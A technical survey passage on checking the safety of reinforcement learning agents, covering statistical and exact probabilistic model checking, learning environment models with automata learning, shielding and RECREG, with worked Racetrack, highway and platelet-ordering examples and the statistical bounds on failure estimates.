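If a heat map reveals a weak region, the obvious next step is to train the agent there. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023) automates this step. Its training program stops at regular intervals and checks the agent from one representative state in each region, which in Racetrack means each position of the car. The program can then start more episodes in weak regions, or it can more often reuse the experience from episodes that started there when it updates the network.

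The check can also measure something other than the reward, such as the probability of reaching the goal. This probability makes a poor reward, because the agent would receive nothing until it first reached the goal by chance, but it works well as a criterion for choosing where to train next. On Racetrack and on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with obstacles and doors, the method raised this probability and made performance more even across the map.

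This approach only works if episodes can begin almost anywhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks that have only a few starting states. Its program keeps an archive of states from earlier episodes and restarts training from some of them. It more often selects states with high regret, meaning a large gap between what the agent achieves from there and what the best agent could achieve. The best achievable result is unknown during training, so the program substitutes the best result so far from similar states, or 1 if there is none.

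On a Racetrack map with two starting cells in one corner, ordinary deep Q-learning produced an agent that reached the goal with probability 0.5. Go-Explore, which restarts from archived states without checking how well the agent does there, reached 0.65, and the new method reached 0.74. A formal model suits training with restarts because its states are short lists of numbers and the program can restart from any of them, whereas in many external simulators the agent would first have to drive to the chosen state.

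### Exact checking with COOL-MC

DSMC gives estimates. For exact probabilities, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, connected reinforcement learning to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic models. (Dennis Gross, who develops COOL-MC, is not the Timo Gros behind DSMC.) The modeller writes the MDP in the PRISM language, in which braking at (4, 2) looks like this:

```
[brake] d=4 & v=2 -> 0.8:(d'=3)&(v'=1) + 0.2:(d'=2);
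```

The line begins with the name of the action, followed by the guard, as in a B operation, and then the possible results with their probabilities. Here the prime marks the new value.

COOL-MC builds only the part of the MDP that the policy can reach. It starts in the initial state and gets an action from the network. It adds every state this action can lead to, along with the transition probabilities, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Then it passes the finished chain to Storm. For the policy that always brakes, it would build the five states in the table above plus "stopped" and "crash", but not (1, 3), which the car can reach only by accelerating.

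How much this saves varies greatly between tasks:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 |

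A trained taxi driver keeps to a few routes, so its policy removes most states from the model. In the collision task, the agent and two moving obstacles can end up almost anywhere on the grid, so the policy removes few states, though it does remove three quarters of the transitions. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid but could check the chain. The 12 × 12 grid was too large even as a chain. Building the model took much longer than checking it (3,106 seconds against 226 for the 10 × 10 grid), and COOL-MC has to call the network in every state.

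COOL-MC also accepts agents trained in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of training environments. Gross and colleagues trained a Gym agent to cross a frozen lake, where only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. They checked the agent in a PRISM model of the same lake and found that it fell into the water with probability 0.18. But COOL-MC does not test whether the PRISM model matches the environment in which the agent learned. If the two differ, the exact result applies only to the PRISM model. A developer can avoid this problem by training the agent in the PRISM model, which COOL-MC can present to the agent as a Gym environment.

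COOL-MC can also analyze the effect of poor sensors. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the tool then allows every action that the policy would take at any of them. Some states now have more than one possible action, so the result is a small MDP instead of a chain, and Storm calculates a best and a worst case.

### An agent that orders blood platelets

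Blood platelets last about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away. If it orders too few, patients may go without. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent to place these orders and checked it exactly.

The model describes a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state contains the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups, and the order on its way. One unit stands for four real platelet pools, and the store holds up to 30 units. The agent may order as many units as fit, but only on weekdays. Daily demand is random, and its average ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. In training, the penalty for a missing unit was five times the penalty for an expired one.

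The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and more than 20 million transitions. The chain that Gross built to study stockouts has 5,209 states, about 0.3 per cent of the full number, and 41,987 transitions. Each day takes two steps in the model, one for the order and one for the demand. Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the probability that the stock runs out is 2.9 per cent, and the probability that the store fills up completely is about 1.1 per cent.

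Gross also asked whether staff would see a stockout coming. Using PRISM's "until" operator, he calculated the probability that the stock stays at 5 units or more until it runs out. This was 1.5 per cent, about half of the 2.9 per cent for all stockouts. Gross concludes that half of all stockouts come without warning and that a gradual decline precedes the rest. The claim about gradual decline does not quite follow. The formula covers the whole run, so a brief shortage in the second week counts as a warning of a stockout in the twelfth, even if the store was well stocked in between. The share without useful warning may therefore be higher than half.

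The definition of a stockout also misses some shortages. The model adds each day's order to the stock in the same step that it subtracts the demand, so the store counts as empty only if nothing was on order. A weekday on which patients went without platelets would not count if a delivery arrived the next morning. The 2.9 per cent is exact for this formula, but a blood bank would probably want one that counts such days.

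In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6 and rebuilt the chain. The agent had ordered 14 units in 11.8 per cent of the reachable states, yet the probability of a stockout only fell from 2.9 to 2.87 per cent. He infers that the agent places these orders when there is already enough stock. Another possible explanation is that the agent rarely visits these states, since the 11.8 per cent figure doesn't account for how often each state occurs.

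For the full MDP, the optimal result is a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion and a store that never fills. Gross writes of one optimal policy, but model checkers usually minimise one probability at a time, so the two figures may come from different policies. An agent that never orders anything will never fill the store either. Even so, the trained agent runs out of platelets roughly 90 million times as often as the lowest rate possible in the model. That minimum depends on assumptions about very unusual days, however, and Gross cut off daily demand at 20 units.

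### Policies that choose at random

Some algorithms, including the Proximal Policy Optimization used for the platelet agent, learn a probability for each action. In the platelet study, COOL-MC took a single action in each state. The results therefore apply to a blood bank that does the same. If the agent draws its action at random, the chain needs a weighted sum over the actions:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

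Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. Suppose the driver at (4, 2) brakes with probability 0.7, keeps the speed with probability 0.3, and always brakes afterwards. The car moves to (3, 1) with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and to (2, 2) with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44. The crash probability is 0.56 × 0.008 + 0.44 × 0.36, or about 0.163. An analyst who considered only the most likely action would get 0.0784, less than half the true risk.

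Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two calculations on trained agents. Both gave an agent crossing a busy road a 70 per cent chance of reaching the other side. For Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall, the calculation using only the most likely actions gave a collision probability of 0, and the full calculation gave 1. The second number may sound worse than it is, because the property had no time limit, and in a game that goes on indefinitely, even a tiny risk at each step can add up to certainty. A limit of 200 steps, as in the platelet study, would have been more informative.

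The full calculation takes a lot of computation because the chain has to include every action the agent might take. For Crazy Climber, the chain had 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the calculation took 1,313 seconds instead of 146. A sampler avoids this problem by drawing the action at random in each step, just as it draws the result.

### Sampling and exact checking compared

| | Sampling with modes | Exact checking with COOL-MC and Storm |
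|---|---|---|
| Memory | the same for any size of model | grows with the reachable states and transitions |
| Answer | an estimate that is probably within a chosen margin | a calculated probability |
| Starting states | new runs for each one | all states of the chain at once |
| Rare events | may need an enormous number of runs | need no extra runs |
| Environment | a model that a program can execute | a finite model with every possible next state and its probability |

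Sampling can handle much larger models because it stores only the current state. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note that it easily handles billions of states. Storm's limit in the collision task was below three million, although a computer with more memory would raise it. The choice of method also depends on how much of the MDP the agent uses, which was very little for the platelet agent. COOL-MC might therefore also handle a large Racetrack map if the agent always starts in the same place and keeps to one route.

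Exact checking is far better for rare failures. With a margin of 0.01, DSMC cannot distinguish a driver who crashes once in 1,000 runs from one who never crashes. It would almost certainly estimate a zero probability of falling for the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes. In the platelet model, an analyst would have to simulate the optimal policy about 3 billion times to see one stockout, whereas Storm calculated the probability directly.

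Both methods need a model of the environment, but they need different things from it. A sampler only needs a program that produces the next state, so positions and speeds can be real numbers. COOL-MC needs a complete list of next states, so the modeller would first have to round every position and speed on Vu's highway. That would give 10⁴⁰ states, and even a small part of them could be far too many.

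### A model in place of the simulator

A probabilistic model lets the developer do more than Vu's arrangement does. The developer can start a run in any state, make the road more slippery by changing one number, and calculate how well the best possible agent would do. The highway simulator doesn't allow that last calculation, so nobody can say how many of the crashes on Vu's highway were avoidable.

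On the other hand, the developer loses a safeguard. A mismatch between Vu's B model and the highway simulator can reveal a mistake in either, but when the model is the only simulator, there is nothing to compare it with. Gros and colleagues found such a mistake in earlier Racetrack models. Those models detected crashes by checking points along the car's path, but the number of points depended only on the car's horizontal speed. A car moving one cell to the right and five cells up could therefore jump over a wall. The researchers corrected the rule, but a network trained and checked in the old model could have learned to jump over walls and still passed every test.

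Modelling errors also have different consequences, because Vu's model can safely allow too much, whereas an error in a probability is not reliably safe in either direction. If the modeller assumes that other drivers brake hard once in 1,000 seconds when they actually do so once in 100, the calculated risk may be far too low. The rules supply the probabilities for a board game or a racetrack on squared paper, but somebody has to estimate them for traffic, and recorded runs are the natural place to start.

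## Learning the formal model from simulation runs

A developer who has to estimate probabilities from recorded runs often has no list of states either, because nobody has written a model of the environment. Automata learning methods can supply both the states and the probabilities by inferring a finite model of a system from recorded sequences of its inputs and outputs. For an agent in a simulator, the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs describe the resulting states. The learned model is an MDP, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse like one written by hand.

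IOALERGIA is a widely used algorithm for learning the formal model from simulation runs. It reads traces in which labels and actions alternate, such as "clear road, accelerate, close behind a car, brake, clear road". It needs a small set of labels because it looks for situations that recur.

### From observations to labels

When positions and speeds are real numbers, a simulator practically never produces the same state twice. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, developed a method named CASTLE that turns such states into labels before IOALERGIA sees them:

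1. CASTLE reduces the number of variables. It can do this automatically with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that best predict the agent's actions. Alternatively, a developer picks features by hand and checks that a small decision tree can predict the actions from them about as well as from the full state.
2. A clustering algorithm groups states that lie close together, and the number of the group becomes the label.
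3. CASTLE marks the initial states, the goal states and the bad states, such as a crash.

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) tests CASTLE on four standard control tasks, using 2,500 recorded runs of a trained agent for each. The recordings for each task contained 210,000 to 560,000 steps, and no state occurred twice. The learned models had only 213 to 1,122 states.

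To test such a small model, Muškardin used a model checker to compute the policy most likely to succeed in the model, then ran that policy in the real simulator. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags, the policy succeeded in 81 per cent of runs with hand-picked features but only 35 per cent with the automatic reduction. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing up within 100 steps, the success rates were 42 and 4 per cent. This is a weak test for validation, because a model can be good enough to find a sensible policy and still give a badly wrong crash probability.

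### One merge in numbers

IOALERGIA combines all traces into a tree, in which traces that begin the same way share a branch. Suppose an agent on the toy highway always accelerates, and 100 short runs give this tree:

```
R: clear (start)      100 runs accelerate
├── A: close           30 runs accelerate → 3 crash, 27 clear
└── C: clear           70 runs accelerate
    ├── B: close       20 runs accelerate → 3 crash, 17 clear
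    └── D: clear       50 runs end here
```

The tree treats a clear road at the start and a clear road one second later as different states. The algorithm looks for nodes that it can merge because they have the same label and similar futures. To compare two nodes, it takes the number of times each action was tried (n₁ and n₂) and the number of times a given label followed (f₁ and f₂). It treats the nodes as different if

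|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

This test is based on Hoeffding's bound, a formula for how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. The developer chooses α, and a smaller α requires stronger evidence of a difference. With α = 0.05, the square root at the front is 1.358.

The share of runs that ended up close behind a car is 30/100 = 0.300 for R and 20/70 = 0.286 for C. The difference of 0.014 is below the limit of 0.298, so the merge is still allowed. R and C must also have similar futures further down, so the algorithm compares A with B. Their crash shares are 0.10 and 0.15, and the difference of 0.05 is far below the limit of 0.552. The remaining nodes have no recorded continuation that could rule out the merge.

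The algorithm therefore merges R with C and A with B, and adds up their counts. Of 170 accelerations on a clear road, 50 ended close behind a car, a probability of 0.29. Of 50 accelerations close behind a car, 6 ended in a crash, a probability of 0.12. The resulting three-state model is much like the toy highway, where the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1.

The limit of 0.552 is worrying if the model will be used for safety. If 12 of the 20 runs in B had crashed instead of 3, the shares would be 0.10 and 0.60, and the test would still allow the merge. The model would then give a crash probability of 15/50 = 0.30, which is wrong for both situations. The test prevents a merge only when the data show a clear difference, which is rare in small samples. It needs about 91,000 visits to each node to distinguish a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

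Pearson's chi-squared test is more sensitive here. It measures how far the counts are from those expected if both nodes were the same state, which would be 9 crashes in A and 6 in B. For 3 and 12 crashes, the test statistic is 12.0 (with the usual correction for small counts), well above the limit of 3.84, so the nodes are not merged. Muškardin built both tests into a related algorithm that learns by querying the system. In his example of a faulty coffee machine, one state gave 147 coffees and 7 failures, and another gave 65 and 16. The chi-squared test distinguishes these two states, which the Hoeffding test would treat as one.

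### Comparing two agents in the same situations

A learned model can also guide tests of the agents themselves. Muškardin's thesis uses differential testing, in which two agents face the same situations and the developer compares how often each one fails. When the failures are safety violations such as crashes, this is differential safety testing. The thesis takes this approach because an agent's crashes alone do not show whether a better agent could have avoided them, and a learned model may be too inaccurate to calculate the best possible result.

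The program selects the situations using the agents' own estimates. For each state, it takes the difference between the highest and lowest Q values over all actions, which is large when the choice of action matters. In the earlier example, the driver's values ranged from 5.1 to 6.2, so the difference is 1.1. For each cluster, the program adds up these differences over all visits during a set of episodes, and it selects the clusters with the highest totals.

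CASTLE then refines the learned model for a few rounds with the selected cluster as the goal, and the model checker computes the policy most likely to reach it. In each test run, this policy controls the simulation until it reaches the cluster, and then one of the two agents takes over until the episode ends. The run counts as a failure if it ends in a bad state, and as inconclusive if the policy never reaches the cluster. The agents take turns, so both get about the same number of runs.

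The program uses Fisher's exact test to check whether one agent is less safe than the other. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as extreme as the observed one would be if both agents had the same failure rate. The difference counts as significant if this probability is below 0.05. If one agent fails in 9 of 20 runs and the other in 2 of 20, the probability is 0.031, so the first agent is significantly less safe. If the first agent fails in 8 runs instead, the probability is 0.065, and testing continues.

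Muškardin compared agents trained with the DQN and PPO algorithms in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the CASTLE paper, reports that such tests revealed significant differences in how often the compared agents failed.

The design has some weaknesses. The program repeats Fisher's test after every run and stops at the first significant result, so the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good agents can exceed 5 per cent. The test also misses faults that both agents share. The selection favours common situations. A cluster with 200 visits and an average difference of 1.1 scores 220, whereas a cluster with 10 visits and a difference of 15 scores 150, even though a mistake there may be far more serious. If the agent wrongly rates all its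 actions as equally good in a dangerous state, that state scores close to zero.

*Learning from the Test* (2026) presents Delta, a newer approach that needs neither a model of the environment nor access to the agent's internals. Delta looks for crashes and for suboptimal behaviour. However, it assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic. On a slippery road, where the same action can succeed once and fail the next time, a tester still needs repeated runs and a statistical test.

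### Relearning the model during training

The work described so far recorded runs of agents that were already trained. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learned the model while the agent was still learning, and used it to block dangerous actions. Their agent moved through grid worlds with pits and with slippery tiles on which it could slide in a direction it had not chosen. For the model, they replaced the agent's coordinates with the type of terrain and a list of the neighbouring tiles that contained a pit, so distant tiles with the same terrain and the same pattern of neighbouring pits got the same label.

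Training began without a model, and every action was allowed. After each 1,000 episodes, IOALERGIA learned a new model from all the traces collected so far. A model checker then calculated, for each state and action, the highest probability of avoiding a pit for the next two steps. The shield blocked an action if this probability was less than 95 per cent of that of the safest action in that state. Each experiment had 30 of these rounds, or 30,000 episodes, and the researchers ran it 30 times.

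They tested 24 grid worlds, in three layouts with eight sizes each:

| Layout | Three smallest maps | Larger maps |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag, with pits beside the direct route | hardly any difference | fewer violations on average with the shield |
| Walls, with pits and walls in the way | hardly any difference | fewer violations with the shield |
| Slippery shortcuts past the pits | hardly any difference | hardly any difference |

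At first, agents on the zigzag maps fell into pits almost every time. On the fourth-smallest map, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and the unshielded agents after about twice as many, and violations fell accordingly. On the two largest zigzag maps, the unshielded agents still did not reliably reach the goal after 30,000 episodes. On the largest, the number of violations varied greatly between repetitions until the end of training, and Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned models lacked information relevant to safety.

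On the wall maps, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the map had tiles. On the three smallest maps, the model had slightly more states than the map had tiles, so the agent gained nothing from the abstraction. The labels were part of the reason. When tiles share a label but have different surroundings further away, IOALERGIA has to distinguish them by the path that led there, which adds states.

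### What RECREG guarantees

The shield in the grid worlds came with no guarantee, because IOALERGIA converges to the true model only as the amount of data grows without limit. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) aims to give guarantees for an unknown environment. It trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. Before each step, it calculates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy chooses every action after that. If this probability is below a threshold, the agent may take the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

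RECREG can handle safety properties that depend on the past, such as the rule that the car must never spend three seconds in a row close behind another. A small automaton counts these seconds, and RECREG adds the count to the state of the MDP. A violation is then a state in which the count is three, and the framework has to calculate the probability of reaching such a state.

RECREG has three modes. In the exact mode, the developer supplies the true transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first training episode. In the model-based mode, it estimates the probabilities from observed data and checks for violations within a finite number of steps. In the model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action without building a model.

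The guarantee holds only if the backup policy is safe enough from every initial state, the risk check before each step is correct, and the thresholds for the individual steps add up to no more than the total risk that the developer accepts. For a highway run of 60 steps with a total risk of 1 per cent, an equal split gives each step a threshold of 0.01/60, or 1 in 6,000.

Checking such a small threshold with estimated probabilities requires a lot of data. If an action has never caused a violation in n tries, its true risk is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so it takes about 18,000 tries without a violation to show that the risk of a single action is below 1 in 6,000. Errors also add up over steps. If the estimates for one step are off by at most e, the probability of a violation within H steps can be off by up to H · e. With e = 0.001 and H = 10, that is 0.01, or sixty times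 the threshold.

A shorter horizon reduces this error but misses later dangers. In the example of the car heading for a wall, a driver who keeps the speed at (4, 2) cannot crash in that step, so a one-step check would find no risk. But the car then crashes with probability 0.36 even if it brakes from there on. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version for larger tasks that uses a neural network to predict what will happen. This version reduced violations in their experiments, but its guarantee holds only if the network's predictions are calibrated.

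### When the learned model is wrong

Error bounds cover only the randomness of the sample. Suppose a developer uses the label "car 30 to 40 metres ahead", which omits that car's speed. In 10,000 recorded accelerations with this label, the car ahead was travelling at a similar speed 9,500 times, and nothing happened. It was almost stationary the other 500 times, and the agent crashed in 400 of them. The model gives a crash probability of 4 per cent, and Hoeffding's bound puts the error at no more than 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. But behind an almost stationary car, the crash probability is about 80 per cent. If braking is completely safe, the shield from the grid worlds would still permit acceleration there, because the model's 96 per cent probability of avoiding a crash is above the shield's limit of 95.

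More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. IOALERGIA can separate the two cases if the labels before them differ, for example if a stationary car usually appears after a traffic jam that has its own label. If the earlier labels and actions are the same, it has to put both cases into one state.

CASTLE's automatic reduction may make this mistake more likely for a bad agent, because it keeps the variables that predict the agent's actions. If an agent ignores the speed of the car ahead, that speed does not help predict its actions, and the reduction may discard it. The model would then lack the variable a developer needs to find the fault. Picking features by hand avoids this problem only if the developer already knows what is dangerous.

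Unvisited states are a different problem because the model has no estimates for them at all. In the grid worlds, Tappler and colleagues assumed during training that an untried action leaves the agent where it is, so that the agent could explore. For the final shield, they propose the opposite assumption, that every untried action leads to a violation. This is safer after training, but it cannot protect the agent while it is still collecting its first data and has to fall into some pits before the model contains any.

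The cautious assumption also does not cover rare results of familiar actions. If other drivers brake hard once in 1,000 seconds, an agent that has accelerated 100 times in a given state has about a 90 per cent chance of never having seen it happen there. The model then gives hard braking a probability of zero, and because the action is well known, nothing marks the result as missing.

Sampling more runs where the model is in use helps with some of these gaps. After learning its initial model, CASTLE typically ran 25 further rounds of 50 episodes, each controlled by a policy computed from the latest model. If the model is wrong about a state on the way to the goal, the new runs will probably pass through that state and correct the error. But these policies steer the agent toward the goal and away from states that the model labels as dangerous, so the estimates for those states improve least.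 The shielded agent in the grid worlds has a similar bias. When its shield wrongly permits an action, the resulting falls correct the next model, but a wrongly blocked action produces no new data that could show it is safe.

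## What can be checked statistically, and with what certainty

A developer can estimate how often an agent fails without learning a model of its environment, by running the agent many times, counting the failures, and calculating how far the observed failure rate could be from the true rate. This method, called statistical model checking, works for any property that a program can evaluate on a finite trace.

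### One value per run

Here are the first observations of an invented highway run:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | middle | middle | right | right | right | right |
| Speed (m/s) | 25 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Gap to the car in front (m) | 42 | 31 | 22 | 14 | 9 | 12 |

Each property reduces such a trace to a yes, a no or a number:

| Kind of property | Example | Value for this run |
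|---|---|---|
| Condition at every step | the gap is never below 10 m | no, because of second 4 |
| Condition at the end | the car finishes in the right lane | yes |
| Reaching a state within a time limit | the car is in the right lane within 3 s | yes |
| Timing | time until the car is in the right lane | 2 s |
| Average | speed | 22.3 m/s |
| Sum | number of observations in the right lane | 4 |

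In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) put all of these into one form. A function assigns a number to each run, and the developer wants to know its mean over all possible runs. For a yes/no property, the number is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the mean is the probability that a run satisfies the property. A developer can also check whether this probability meets a threshold, for example whether at least 98 per cent of runs are free of crashes, but this takes more than one run.

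The property being checked includes the length of the run. If 97.4 per cent of one-minute runs are crash-free and the risk stays constant, only about 77 per cent of ten-minute runs will be crash-free. Runs that end early also distort comparisons. An agent that crashes after five seconds has had little time to break the speed limit, so crashing early may improve its result on that property.

Averages are ambiguous too. Suppose one run averages 21 metres per second over 60 seconds, and another averages 29 but crashes after 10 seconds. The mean of the two averages is 25 metres per second, but the mean speed over all 70 seconds is about 22.

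### Properties without a deadline

A finite run without food cannot refute the claim that Pac-Man eventually eats, and neither can a large sample of such runs. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the chance of heads on each toss is above zero, however small, and 0 otherwise. Both values are still possible after a million tails in a row.

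If we also know that the chance of heads is either zero or at least 1 per cent, 299 tails in a row rule out the second case with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. Such an assumption helps much less for an agent, because reaching a goal can take several lucky steps. If it takes five, each with probability 0.05, the chance of success is only about 3 in 10 million per attempt, so many more runs are needed.

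Without assumptions, finite runs can give either a lower or an upper limit on a probability over unlimited time, but not both. If 900 of 1,000 runs reach the right lane within a minute, the probability of eventually reaching it is at least about 88 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The sample gives no upper limit, because the other 100 cars might have changed lanes a second later. For a safety property over unlimited time, the runs give only an upper limit on the probability that the agent stays safe, because a car that doesn't crash in the first minute might still crash later.

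As in the Pac-Man game, adding a deadline to an "eventually" property makes it possible to decide for each run whether the property holds. SimB's property "Predicate Eventually" includes a deadline because SimB only checks the part of a run between a starting and an ending condition. The ending condition can be a number of steps, a time or a formula. Vu used such deadlines to check a protocol in which ten network nodes elect a leader using random choices. In theory the protocol finishes with probability 1. Of 10,000 simulated elections, 99.46 per cent finished within 250 steps and all finished within 500. The first result refutes the claim that every election finishes within 250 steps, but not the claim that every election eventually finishes.

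### How many runs does an estimate need?

Hoeffding's bound, which IOALERGIA uses to compare situations, also gives the number of runs needed for an estimate. Let p be the true probability that a run satisfies the property, and p̂ the share of n sampled runs that satisfy it. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more below δ, we set the right-hand side to at most δ and solve for n:

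n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Since ln 40 ≈ 3.689, n must be at least 3.689/0.0002, which means 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence adds relatively few runs, because δ appears only inside a logarithm, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

Hoeffding's bound depends on neither the size of the model nor p. This makes it easy to use, but it requires more runs than necessary for an agent that rarely fails. In Vu's highway study, the more cautious agent with the shield finished 974 of 1,000 runs without a crash. With n = 1,000, the bound gives an error of 4.3 percentage points, which puts the true rate between 93.1 and 100 per cent.

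The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the observed count and is much narrower. Its lower limit is the rate at which 974 or more clean runs would occur with a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its upper limit is the rate at which 974 or fewer would occur with that probability. The interval runs from about 96.2 to 98.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level applies to the method. If many developers tested agents this way, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate of the agent tested, but nobody could tell which intervals did not.

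Budde and colleagues recommend this interval over Hoeffding's bound. Even in the worst case, where half of all runs fail, it needs 9,701 runs for the precision that Hoeffding's bound reaches with 18,445. A developer who expects few failures can reduce the number further by working in two steps. The first step uses part of the permitted error on a sample that gives a rough range for p. The developer then calculates how many new runs the worst rate in that range requires. If 974 of 1,000 runs in the first sample finish without a failure, fewer than 2,000 further runs are enough for an error of 0.01.

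Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 974 clean runs out of 1,000, it gives 96.4 to 98.4 per cent, which is close to the exact result. But for 1,000 clean runs out of 1,000, it gives 100 to 100 per cent, as if 1,000 runs could prove that the agent never crashes. Budde and colleagues found formulas of this kind in widely used tools. Ten of the tools they examined let the user specify the precision and then determine how many runs to simulate, but only two of these used a method with a proven guarantee by default.

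### When no run fails

Suppose 1,000 runs contain no crash. If the crash probability per run is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so a crash rate of almost 0.3 per cent is still compatible with the spotless record. For n clean runs, the same calculation gives the 95 per cent limit of about 3/n already used for RECREG. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6/n. (The two-sided exact interval gives 3.7/n at 95 per cent, because it reserves half of the permitted error for the other direction.)

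The limit falls slowly:

| Crash rate to rule out, per run | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Simulated driving, at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

All the runs must be free of crashes. A single crash raises the last figure to about 4.7 million. Even a crash rate of one in a million is not especially low for a car, since it means one crash every 1.9 years of continuous driving. Rare-event methods, which steer the simulation towards failures, can reduce the number of runs needed.

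### Averages, sums and the worst runs

Hoeffding's bound also works for speeds, distances and rewards if the developer knows in advance that every run's value will lie between limits a and b. The error is then b − a times as large as for a probability. For the average speed in 1,000 runs, with limits of 0 and 40 metres per second, the error is 40 × 0.043, or about 1.7 metres per second. The developer can't use the lowest and highest speeds in the sample as limits, because the next run may lie outside them.

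The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, makes better use of the data. It covers the whole cumulative distribution, meaning the share of runs at or below each value x. With probability 1 − δ, the observed share differs from the true share by no more than

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every x simultaneously. For 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, Δ is again 0.043. To find the lowest possible mean, the developer replaces the highest 4.3 per cent of the values with the lower limit. For the highest possible mean, the developer replaces the lowest 4.3 per cent with the upper limit. If every run averaged 21 metres per second, the true mean would lie between 20.1 and 21.8. Hoeffding's interval runs from 19.3 to 22.7, twice as wide.

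DKW also lets a developer who records how long each run takes to reach the right lane estimate the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 or 30 seconds from one sample. All these estimates are correct to within 4.3 percentage points at the same time, so the error bound still holds if the developer chooses the deadline after seeing the results.

A mean does not show how bad the worst runs are. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses DKW to estimate quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk. For a quantity such as the smallest gap in a run, the conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst few per cent of runs. Suppose a developer wants to know the gap below which 5 per cent of runs fall. With 1,000 runs, DKW places it between the 8th and the 93rd smallest gap in the sample. For the worst 1 per cent, 1,000 runs give no useful lower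 limit because Δ is larger than 1 per cent, and the developer would need more than 18,000 runs to get one.

Budde and colleagues tested the method on a model with 17 billion states in which someone collects coupons until the set is complete. After 1,000 runs, the number of draws needed for 30 per cent of collectors to finish was 10 or 11. The method gave a lower limit of 11.8 for the average number of draws, but no upper limit.

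Sums with no deadline generally have no upper limit. A collector could be unlucky for any length of time, and a few extremely long runs could raise the true average a great deal without appearing in the sample. The textbook confidence interval is especially unreliable here. In one small model where a rare path carried a large reward, the group found that 95 per cent intervals from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. The problem disappears if there is a deadline or a highest possible total.

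### Estimation and hypothesis tests in SimB

Estimation is one of two checks that SimB offers on a set of simulated runs. The user chooses a property, a desired value d and a tolerance ε, and SimB checks whether the estimate lies between d − ε and d + ε. According to ProB's documentation, the estimate can be the minimum, mean or maximum over all runs. In one of Vu's examples, 49.93 per cent of a million coin tosses were heads, which is within the chosen tolerance of 0.1 percentage points around 50 per cent.

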